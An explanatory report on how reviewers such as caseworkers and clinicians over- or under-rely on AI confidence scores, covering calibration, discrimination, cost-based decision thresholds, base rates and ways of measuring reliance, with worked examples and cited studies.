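# Over-trust in AI confidence scores, and how to judge AI decisions well under pressure

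## What a confidence score is and who has to judge it

A confidence score is an AI system's stated certainty that its answer is right. It can be a number ("95%"), a label ("high") or a phrase ("I am fairly sure"). Such scores accompany AI answers in medicine, policing and other fields where a person, here called the reviewer, has the authority to accept or override the AI's decision. Reviewers include clinicians, judges, arbitrators, caseworkers and content moderators. Researchers in psychology, human factors, medicine and human-computer interaction have found that reviewers both accept wrong answers that look certain and reject right answers that look doubtful.

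Suppose a caseworker at a benefits agency has five minutes for a file. An AI system has compared the claimant's bank records with her declared income and recommends stopping her payments. The screen shows "95% confident" beside the recommendation. The caseworker can accept or override the recommendation, and either ruling is final. In this report, "arbitration" means any final human ruling on an AI decision, including legal arbitration. How much weight the caseworker should give the 95% depends on what kind of number it is, which the screen does not show.

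A confidence score helped put a Florida man in jail. In November 2023 a stranger tried to lure a young girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. Police had images of him run through a face recognition system, which returned Robert Dillon, who lived some 300 miles away. WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool* (2026) gives the result as a "93% match"; Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026), citing the police report, gives it as "93 percent confidence". Deputies arrested Dillon in August 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges once his lawyer produced evidence that he had been at work that day. Dillon is now suing, and his complaint, quoted in Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*, alleges that the investigating officer treated the output as a "near-certain identification". If so,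 the officer showed automation bias, the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. But this is a plaintiff's account, and the warrant also rested on a restaurant employee's having picked Dillon's photo out of a lineup.

A match score measures how alike two images are, which is different from confidence that they show the same person. The police needed the probability that Dillon was the man in the restaurant, which even a close likeness cannot establish on its own. As noted in the complaint, if the real suspect is not in the database, every candidate the system returns is wrong, whatever the score.

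### Where the number comes from

Many scores come from a classifier, a model that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of categories, such as fraud and no fraud. For each category *k* the model computes a raw number *z<sub>k</sub>*. A function called softmax then turns the raw numbers into positive shares that add up to one, and the largest share becomes the score:

$$\hat{p} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

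The shares compare only the categories the model can choose from. If no category fits the case, the shares still add up to one, and the largest may still be high. The arithmetic also doesn't guarantee that answers with a share of 0.95 are right 95 times in 100. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the average confidence of an image classifier, modern at the time, was well above its accuracy.

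A language model offers a different quantity. It writes its answer in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a probability given all the text before it. The product of these is the probability of the whole answer *y* to the question *x*:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Multiplying token probabilities gives long answers low scores, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead. Either way, the score measures how likely the wording is. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, observed that when a claim can be phrased in many ways, each phrasing may have a low probability even if there is little doubt about the claim itself. The score also depends on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open language models on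 four sets of questions and varied only the preceding text, leaving the answers and their correctness unchanged. The mean token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers.

Chatbot users seldom see token probabilities and instead see a percentage or phrase that the model has written about its own answer. *ConfTuner* (2025) stresses that "Confidence: 80%" is a sequence of generated tokens, not a measurement. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity contains well-calibrated information about their accuracy, but that stated confidence lies in a nearly unrelated direction (a cosine similarity below 0.04, where zero means no alignment). Stated scores also tend to cluster. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*,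 Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) collected scores from three small open models. Fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5, and the wrong answers clustered at the same high values as the right ones. Training can change how stated confidence behaves. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state percentages about its arithmetic, and these stayed moderately calibrated on types of problem it had not trained on.

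Finally, some systems use labels or bands set by a designer. In one version of their experiment, Lin and colleagues used five words, each covering a probability band 0.2 wide. Commercial products follow no common scheme. In face recognition, SAFR's *How do I interpret the % match* labels everything up to 82% "Different face", while ZipID, which compares a selfie with an identity photo, calls 76–89% a "Strong match", so 80% means opposite things in the two products. SAFR's scale also runs past 100%, because 100% means only that the difference between the two images equals a threshold the user can configure. Some police systems show no score. According to an expert's affidavit published by NACDL (2019), the American association of criminal defence lawyers, analysts might see "Match 96.03%", a whole number out of an unknown total, or just a ranked list of faces.

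The caseworker's "95% confident" could come from any of these sources. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn that the signals are not interchangeable even within one model, because its token probabilities may be well calibrated while its stated confidence is badly calibrated, or the reverse. Only a comparison of past scores with past outcomes can show whether answers scored "95%" are right about 95 times in 100.

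### Calibration and discrimination

Such a comparison can test two separate properties of a score, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy, so in a perfectly calibrated score, 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. The table shows three imaginary scores for the same 100 answers, of which 80 are right.

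| Score | Confidence shown | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 80% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Inflated | 99% | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Inflated | 90% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Informative | 95% | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| Informative | 20% | 20 | 4 | 16 |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated but useless for judging any single case, because every answer gets the same score. The inflated score is badly calibrated, because answers marked 90% are always wrong, but it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. The informative score is calibrated and separates them fairly well, but 4 of its 80 answers marked 95% are wrong, and the score doesn't show which 4. Calibration is a property of a group of answers. If the caseworker's system is calibrated, about one in twenty recommendations marked 95% is wrong, and any particular recommendation with that score may be one of them.

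The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by their confidence, takes in each bin the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of all answers. For *n* answers in *M* bins, where *B<sub>m</sub>* is the set of answers in bin *m*, Guo and colleagues write this as

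$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here acc is the share of right answers in the bin, and conf is the bin's average confidence. The constant and informative scores both have an ECE of zero. The inflated score has an ECE of 0.8 × |1 − 0.99| + 0.2 × |0 − 0.90| = 0.188. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins. A single bin holding both the 90% and the 99% answers would give 0.172.

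The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher score, with ties counted as half, as in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026). The constant score gets 0.5, which is no better than chance, the informative score gets 0.875, and the inflated score gets a perfect 1.

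The constant score may look like a textbook curiosity, but ECE rewards it fully. *JUCAL* (2026) describes how anyone could exploit this: replace a classifier's confidence on every case with its overall accuracy, and the ECE falls to zero while all information about the individual case disappears. Milder versions turn up in real measurements. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three confidence signals whose ECEs, between 0.036 and 0.043, were statistically indistinguishable. The signal built on consensus in the model's behaviour nonetheless had more than double the resolution of stated confidence, resolution being the extent to which accuracy differs from one level of the score to another. (The pooled ECEs came from partly different questions for each signal, so the tie is rough.)

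Poor calibration is also much the easier fault to fix. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured stated confidence in four language models and found ECEs of 0.16 to 0.27. Replacing each stated confidence level with the accuracy observed at that level in earlier answers reduced the ECEs to between 0.005 and 0.032. The scores' AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.60, and this type of correction can't raise it, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which the correction preserves.

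Which property matters more is debatable. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less interpretable and less useful in deployment. They seem to be right when a reviewer sees a score without its history. The caseworker would take the inflated score's 90% for a strong recommendation, when it is a sure sign of error. But an agency that keeps records can relabel the inflated score and get a perfect filter, which it can never get from the constant score.

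*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) illustrates this with artificial confidence scores. In the overconfident version, the best cut-off for believing the AI was 75% instead of 50%. In the underconfident version it was 25%, and in a reversed version low confidence meant that the AI was probably right. An ideal observer who knew the pattern could tell right answers from wrong ones 97% of the time in every version, but the caseworker, who has five minutes and may be using a new system, does not know the pattern.

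High confidence in a wrong answer is not unusual. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) reports a medical test in which the language model GPT-6 Sol gave a probability of at least 0.9 to 180 of its 237 wrong answers. That count alone does not show poor calibration, which also depends on how many right answers had probabilities that high.

### The four outcomes of a ruling

The AI is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts or overrides, so a ruling can turn out in four ways.

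| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct override |

Over-reliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, uses the terms this way. In the benefits case, over-reliance means taking money from a claimant who is entitled to it, and under-reliance means continuing to pay one who is not. Rejecting wrong advice does not guarantee a correct decision when there are more than two options, since a clinician can reject the AI's wrong diagnosis and choose another wrong one.

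The scores in the earlier table limit how well a reviewer can do using the score alone. With the constant score, the reviewer can either accept every answer, which gives 20 cases of over-reliance, or override every answer, which gives 80 cases of under-reliance. With the informative score, a reviewer who accepts at 95% and overrides at 20% makes 4 errors of each type. With the inflated score, a reviewer who takes the numbers at face value accepts all 100 answers and makes 20 errors, while one who has learned to accept only at 99% makes none. To do better than the score allows, the reviewer has to use other evidence, such as the bank records in the file.

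People follow an AI's advice more often when it displays higher confidence, even if it is no more accurate. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people said which of three cities a photo was taken in, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and could then revise their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average displayed confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third. The groups adopted its advice 40%, 57% and 70% of the time respectively. Compared with the 70% group, the 80% group over-relied on the AI more and the 60% group under-relied on it more. The advice improved accuracy by 11.9% when the displayed confidence matched the AI's real accuracy, by 7.2% when it was too high and by 6.5% when it was too low.

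## When a confident AI deserves to be followed

A reviewer can judge well and still accept a wrong answer. If the caseworker's system is calibrated and she has nothing else to go on, accepting every recommendation marked "95%" may be the best she can do, even though some will turn out to be cases of over-reliance. Calling her trust excessive requires a standard for how sure she should be before she accepts. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses as its benchmark a rational decision-maker who correctly perceives, in each case, how likely the AI and the human are to be right, and who therefore makes only unavoidable mistakes.

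### What each mistake costs

Let *p* be the probability that the AI is right, *a* the cost of accepting a wrong answer and *o* the cost of overriding a right one. Correct rulings cost nothing. Accepting then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*a*, and overriding has an expected cost of *po*. Accepting is the better choice when

$$(1-p)\,a < p\,o, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{a}{a+o}$$

The threshold depends only on how much worse one mistake is than the other. Suppose the agency regards stopping an entitled claimant's payments as nine times as bad as continuing to pay someone who is not entitled. The threshold for accepting a recommendation to stop payments is then 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. The caseworker should accept such a recommendation if it is 95% likely to be right and override it if it is 85% likely to be right, although the AI is probably right in both cases. If the AI recommends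 continuing the payments, wrongly overriding it is the worse mistake, so the threshold falls to 10%. A caseworker who applies the same standard throughout will therefore seem to trust recommendations to continue payments more than recommendations to stop them.

The rule comes from decision theory, and *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a general version for classifiers. In Elkan's example, a bank can rationally refuse a large card transaction that is most likely legitimate. The bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent transaction and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, because the refusal annoys the customer. It loses the full amount by approving a fraudulent transaction and earns 2% by approving a legitimate one. The bank should therefore approve a $20 purchase if it is more than 66% likely to be legitimate, but a $1,000 purchase only if it is more than 96%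 likely. The threshold can thus differ from case to case even when the AI and the reviewer stay the same.

The rule needs a true probability, and an uncalibrated score isn't one. If such a score still ranks cases well, one can try different cut-offs on past cases and keep the one with the smallest total loss. SLDS LMU's *Empirical Thresholding*, a set of university slides, illustrates this with loan applications. Lending to a bad customer costs 3 and rejecting a good one costs 1, so the formula gives a threshold of 75%, but for one common type of model the cut-off with the smallest loss in the data was substantially different.

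### Adding the reviewer's own evidence

The *p* in the rule is the probability given everything the reviewer knows, and the AI's score is only part of that. Suppose an AI gives its answer 90% and the reviewer, before seeing it, was 70% sure of the opposite. The simplest way to combine the two is with odds. The AI's 90% is odds of 9 to 1 for its answer, and the reviewer's view is odds of 3 to 7 for the same answer. If both answers were equally likely at the outset, and the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds multiply:

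$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.3}{0.7} = \frac{27}{7}, \qquad p = \frac{27}{34} \approx 0.79$$

The AI's answer is still about 79% likely to be right. A reviewer for whom the two mistakes are equally bad should accept it, while one with a 90% threshold should override. The caseworker is in a closer position. Her AI's 95%, combined with a 70% view to the contrary, comes to 89%, just below her threshold. (All this assumes that the reviewer's 70% is itself calibrated, which is no safer an assumption for people than for machines.)

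Independence is the harder condition to meet. If the caseworker's 70% comes from bank records that the AI has also read, multiplying the odds counts those records twice. If the AI has already used everything in them, her view adds nothing and an AI score of 90% should stay at 90%. Double counting does more harm when the two agree. If she leans 70% *towards* the AI's answer, multiplication turns 90% into 95% without any new evidence, and a borderline recommendation now seems safe. In most real cases the overlap is partial, because a person may notice that the AI has misread an entry. Her view should carry the most weight when it rests on something the AI lacked, such as a phone call in which the claimant explained that a large deposit was a loan from her sister.

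In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model what happens when people treat an AI's information as independent of their own even though the two overlap, a mistake they call correlation neglect. In the model, the benefit of AI advice is the value of what it adds to the person's own information, minus the loss from combining the two badly. If the overlap is small, advice helps even people who make this mistake. If it is moderate, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, and only a sufficiently strong one improves them. If it is large, it is better to let either the person or the AI decide alone. The harm comes entirely from double-counting the shared information, because an ideal reasoner could never lose by seeing an informative recommendation. The model does not settle how much real reviewers double-count, which is an empirical question.

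Other theoretical work reaches similar conclusions by looking at errors instead of information. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that when the AI tends to err where the person does not, some ways of using its predictions are guaranteed to improve decisions. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) shows that a team that picks answers by confidence can beat both its members only if the correlation between their errors is below a certain limit. The limit becomes stricter as the members become more accurate, and two nearly perfect members need nearly independent errors.

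### When the case is contested

Many reviewers do not see a representative sample of an AI's decisions. A tribunal, for example, hears only the cases in which somebody objected. If an AI makes 1,000 decisions with a calibrated score of 95%, 50 of them are wrong. If people contest 40% of the wrong decisions and 4% of the right ones, the tribunal hears 58 cases, and the AI was wrong in 20 of them, or about 34%. These figures are invented, but the error rate will be higher among contested decisions whenever people contest wrong decisions more often than right ones.

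| | Contested | Not contested | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| AI wrong | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Share right | 66% | 97% | 95% |

The AI is right in only 38 of the 58 contested cases, about 66%, although each decision carries a perfectly calibrated score of 95%. People are ten times as likely to contest a wrong decision as a right one, so the odds that a contested decision is right fall from 19:1 to 1.9:1. An arbitrator who relied on the score alone would accept all 58 decisions and be wrong in 20. If accepting a wrong decision does nine times as much harm as overriding a right one, accepting them all does 180 units of harm, while overriding them all does 38. It is better still to look at the evidence in each case. If people contested right and wrong decisions at the same rate, a contested decision would still have a 95% chance of being right.

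In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider two or more parties who make calibrated predictions about a yes/no question, and fixed rules for turning those predictions into a decision, such as averaging them or following whoever is most confident. They prove that unless a rule essentially always defers to the same party, there are situations in which it does worse than even the least accurate party. A 95% prediction that is calibrated by itself may be far from calibrated once you know the other party's prediction. The only exception is complete certainty, since a calibrated prediction of 100% is never wrong. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it shows that calibration alone can't guarantee success, not that averaging usually fails. Peng and colleagues find that independent predictions can help, as can data on how often each party is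 right when they disagree. An agency can't easily arrange independence, but it can record how its contested cases turn out.

When people and an AI disagree, the AI can be right more often. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared the language model GPT-5-mini with more than 420 online participants on tasks that included answering questions about long documents and detecting deception. The model was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and the participants' majority answer was right on 49.9%. The majority was right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, which implies that the model was right and the majority wrong on roughly 28%. When exactly one side was right, it was therefore the model about three times in four. An objection from someone who is generally much less accurate than the AI is weak evidence that the AI is wrong.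 These participants were not specialists, and an experienced caseworker's objection in her own field should count for more.

Low AI confidence is not by itself a reason to override the AI, either. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time, but participants working without help were right only 28.4% of the time. If a yes/no answer is less than 50% likely to be right, the opposite answer is the better choice. But when there are many possible answers, the reviewer's own answer may be even less likely to be right than the AI's.

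### Base rates and unfamiliar cases

A score can also lose its calibration when the mix of cases changes. Suppose the agency calibrated its system on files that investigators had already picked out as suspicious, half of which did involve undeclared income. It now runs the system on all claimants, of whom 5% have undeclared income. Elkan's paper contains a theorem for correcting a probability *p* when the base rate, the share of positive cases in the population, moves from *b* to *b′*. In terms of odds it amounts to

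$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

A score of 95% means odds of guilt of 19 to 1. The base-rate odds were 1 to 1 and are now 1 to 19, so the corrected odds are even, and a file marked "95%" is as likely to be innocent as guilty. This correction assumes that only the proportions of guilty and innocent files have changed, and that the files in each group look the same as before. If claimants start earning money in ways that were absent from the training data, the formula no longer applies, and the agency has to measure accuracy again.

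Rare conditions cause the same trouble when the reviewer sees only a flag and a figure for the system's performance. Suppose a disease affects 1% of patients, and an AI flags 95% of those who have it and 5% of those who do not. Among 10,000 patients, it flags 95 sick people and 495 healthy ones, so a flagged patient has a 16% chance of being sick. A reviewer can easily mistake the 95% for that chance. In *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues suggest that much over-reliance is this kind of base-rate neglect, in which people judge the AI's evidence but forget how common the condition is. They present this as a hypothesis to be tested, and propose an interface that asks the user for an initial probability and calculates the result.

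A reviewer can also correct too much. A score calibrated on her current caseload already includes the base rate, so lowering it because the condition is rare counts the rarity twice. Her own estimate can also support the AI's conclusion even when it is much lower than the AI's. For example, if 10% of claimants have undeclared income and a caseworker puts the probability at 30% after reading a file, her evidence supports an AI's estimate of 90%, because it has raised the probability from 10% to 30%. If her evidence is independent of the AI's, the combined probability is 97%, which is calculated by multiplying the odds of the two estimates and dividing by the odds of the base rate.

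Good overall calibration also doesn't guarantee that a score is reliable for every kind of case. Suppose 20 of 1,000 decisions marked "95%" concern a rare condition, and the AI gets all 20 wrong. If it makes 30 errors among the other 980, the score is still perfectly calibrated, because 95% of all the decisions are correct, but it is useless to anyone with the rare condition.

### How well calibrated current language models are

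Stated confidence varies greatly between models. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and gave a probability for each answer. The measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability *p<sub>i</sub>* and the outcome *y<sub>i</sub>*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

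$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and guessing among four options while always stating 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103, close to the 0.105 scored by a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was newer than several models that beat it. It scored 0.367, and for nearly all its answers it stated a confidence of either about 25% or between 80% and 100%.

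The Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, so it isolates calibration less cleanly than the benchmark's name suggests. Of the three imaginary scores in the earlier table, the constant one is perfectly calibrated but gets 0.160, close to the inflated one's 0.162, while the informative one gets 0.070. But ffrench-Constant and colleagues also compared average confidence with accuracy, and found that the gap depended on the kind of question. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about spatial puzzles and the exact words of well-known books. On questions that nobody could answer without having been at a particular place, it was slightly underconfident, because it stated 25% and guessed right somewhat more often. A single correction for the model's overconfidence would therefore make some of its scores worse.

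The gap between confidence and accuracy can be very large on harder problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. After they removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average stated probability was 61.7%, but it solved only nine, or 10.3%. The ECE was 0.513. The scores still ranked the problems fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.714.

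| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0% |

A mathematician could use these scores to decide which problems to try first, but not to estimate the chance of solving them. The evidence is thin because it comes from one model in one field, with nine successes, and some of the problems shared a method of proof. The model also chose the problems itself, so the sample favours those it overrates. And the scores are forecasts made before any attempt, whereas the caseworker sees the AI's confidence in an answer it has already given.

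Studies disagree on whether token probabilities do better than stated confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work in which stated confidence was better calibrated for models trained to follow instructions. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for successful outputs, are poor at stating confidence, and that their token probabilities usually do better. Kim and Kang list more studies with conflicting results, and show that which measure does better can change with the method of measurement even when the answers are the same.

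Even good calibration may not help much. Xu and colleagues used part of their data to recalibrate GPT-5-mini's stated confidence. The scores were still spread similarly over right and wrong answers, so they were of little use for choosing which questions to hand to a person. The best combination of human and AI answers was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone.

A reviewer is also unlikely to notice miscalibration without help. In Li and colleagues' city-photo experiment, only 26% of the participants who worked with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident.

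### Matching the score to the reviewer's confidence

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, assume that a rational person never becomes less willing to act when her own confidence and the AI's confidence rise. They prove that in some situations everyone who behaves this way falls short of the best possible decisions, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated.

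In this invented example, the AI and the caseworker each estimate the probability that a claimant has undeclared income. Each cell gives the share of claimants who actually do, and all cells hold the same number of files.

| Caseworker's own view | AI shows 40% | AI shows 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 10% | 70% |
| Confident | 70% | 50% |

The AI is calibrated, since the columns average 40% and 60%, matching its scores. The caseworker's confidence is informative too, since the rows also average 40% and 60%. If she should stop payments only when the probability exceeds 60%, she should stop them in the two 70% cells and nowhere else. But if she stops payments when she is confident and the AI shows 40%, she will probably also stop them when she is confident and the AI shows 60%, even though she shouldn't. These probabilities could arise if the same deposits misled both her and the AI at the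 higher score, while her confidence at the lower score came from information the AI didn't have.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a score aligned with the human's confidence if the true probability never falls when the AI's confidence, the human's, or both rise. With a perfectly aligned score, some rule that follows this natural pattern is the best possible rule, and with a nearly aligned one the loss is small. One way to align the AI's score is to calibrate it separately for each level of the reviewer's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. In the example, the AI would show a confident caseworker 70% where it now shows 40%, and 50% where it now shows 60%. The system therefore needs a measure of her confidence before it displays anything.

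The same two researchers tested the idea with 703 people in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025). Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black, and could revise the guess after seeing a calibrated AI's confidence. The experimenters varied alignment by biasing which cards people saw. When their first guess was not the best one, participants in the better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess more often than those in the worst-aligned group, by at least 15 percentage points. But the groups had also seen differently biased cards, and the analysis could only partly adjust for that. A fairer comparison is between the worst-aligned group and another that saw the same cards with a realigned score. The gain there was about 2 points, and the evidence for it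 was strong only among people whose first guess had been the best one.

Alignment may also make it easier to learn when to follow the AI. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, prove that if the score is perfectly aligned, the best policy needs only one cut-off on the AI's confidence for each level of the reviewer's confidence. A reviewer with 5 levels of confidence and an AI with 20 would need to learn 5 cut-offs, whereas without alignment she may have to learn what to do in each of 100 combinations. The proof assumes that she finds out the right answer after every case, but a caseworker rarely does, particularly when she has let the payments continue and nobody looks at the file again.

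A confidence score used for teaching may need to differ from one used for making decisions. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), novices practised estimating probabilities with an AI that was about 94% accurate, then took a test without it. During practice, the researchers displayed the AI's predictions in one of three ways. They conclude that the display best calibrated to the model is not necessarily the best for human learning. But a reviewer with a live case needs a true probability to compare with her threshold, so a display chosen for teaching could lead her to the wrong ruling.

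## How over-reliance is measured

To find out whether reviewers accept AI advice when they should, researchers need to know what a reviewer would have decided without it. Suppose a reviewer rules on 100 yes/no cases. The AI is right in 80 of them, and her rulings agree with it in 92. She may have deferred to the AI almost blindly, or examined every file and usually reached the same answer. The table uses the judgments she made before seeing the AI's answers to show one way the 92 agreements could have arisen.

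| First judgment | AI's answer | Cases | Final ruling agrees with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | 16 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 8 |

She agreed with the AI in 72 cases before she saw its answer. Its advice then changed 20 of her rulings, 12 from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong, so her correct rulings rose from 76 to 80. The 92% agreement rate doesn't show how many rulings the advice changed or whether those changes were correct.

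*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in four medical studies with 330 clinicians. Agreement with the AI reached 81%, but the advice influenced decisions much more in some studies than in others. In the study on MRI scans, the odds that a clinician kept a wrong judgment despite correct advice were about seven times the odds that she changed it to follow the advice.

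Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recorded people's judgments both before and after the advice. But making people commit to an answer just before they see the advice is a form of cognitive forcing, one of the proposed remedies for over-reliance, so it may change the behaviour being measured. Researchers can avoid this by collecting the first judgments in a separate, earlier round, though people sometimes change their answers between rounds even without advice.

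### Accepted errors and reversed judgments

The simplest measure of over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that the reviewer accepts. In the example this is 16 out of 20, or 80%. The measure doesn't require a first judgment, but it includes 8 cases in which she would have made the same mistake alone. The other 8 are negative consultations, in which wrong advice leads a reviewer to reverse a correct first judgment.

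Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, counted negative consultations, meaning changes from right to wrong after incorrect advice, among 28 pathology professionals. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. That threshold is the minimum for a certain genetic test. Of the 560 assisted estimates, 38 (about 7%) were negative consultations, and 29 changed from wrong to right after correct advice. More estimates therefore moved to the wrong side of the threshold than to the right side, even though the average error fell from about 14.4 to 12.0 percentage points.

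The 7% does not measure how often wrong advice overturned a right judgment, because the 560 estimates include many in which the AI was right or the participant was already wrong. In the 100-case example, negative consultations make up 8% of all cases but 67% of the 12 cases in which one was possible. Some of the pathologists' 38 reversals may also be ordinary variation, since nobody repeated the task without the AI.

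Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that count only the cases in which the first judgment and the advice differ and one of them is right:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong first judgments corrected after right advice}}{\text{all wrong first judgments followed by right advice}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right first judgments kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{all right first judgments followed by wrong advice}}$$

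A perfect reviewer would score 100% on both measures. The reviewer in the example has a relative AI reliance of 75% (12/16) and a relative self-reliance of 33% (4/12). In a yes/no task, 100% minus relative self-reliance is the rate of negative consultations among the cases where they could occur.

These measures can rest on very few cases. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, had 52 people diagnose 40 images of imaginary creatures with an AI that was wrong about 12 of them. Two groups under different stakes differed significantly in how much wrong advice they accepted. Their relative self-reliance differed in the same direction, with medians of 33% and 42%, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). Relative self-reliance can be calculated only from those of the 12 images that a participant had first judged correctly.

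Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The 100 participants who saw the AI's advice without explanations switched to its answer in 29.6% of the cases where it was right (relative AI reliance) and kept their own in 71.9% of the cases where it was wrong (relative self-reliance). They therefore switched in 28.1% of the cases where the AI was wrong, almost as often as when it was right. Schemmer and colleagues took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but these participants mostly kept their first answer whatever the AI advised. High self-reliance can therefore come from stubbornness as well as good judgment, and telling the two apart requires a different kind of measure.

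### Sensitivity and the acceptance criterion

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well people can tell a signal from noise and how readily they report one. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to AI advice by counting accepted correct advice as a hit and accepted wrong advice as a false alarm.

Imagine that each of the AI's answers strikes the reviewer as more or less convincing. Right answers are more convincing on average, but some wrong ones are convincing too. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average right answer and the average wrong one, measured in standard deviations. The acceptance criterion, *c*, is how convincing an answer must be before she accepts it. If *H* is the share of right answers she accepts and *F* is the share of wrong answers she accepts, the standard formulas, as given in *Sensitivity or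 Criterion?* (2026), are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(z(H) + z(F)\bigr)$$

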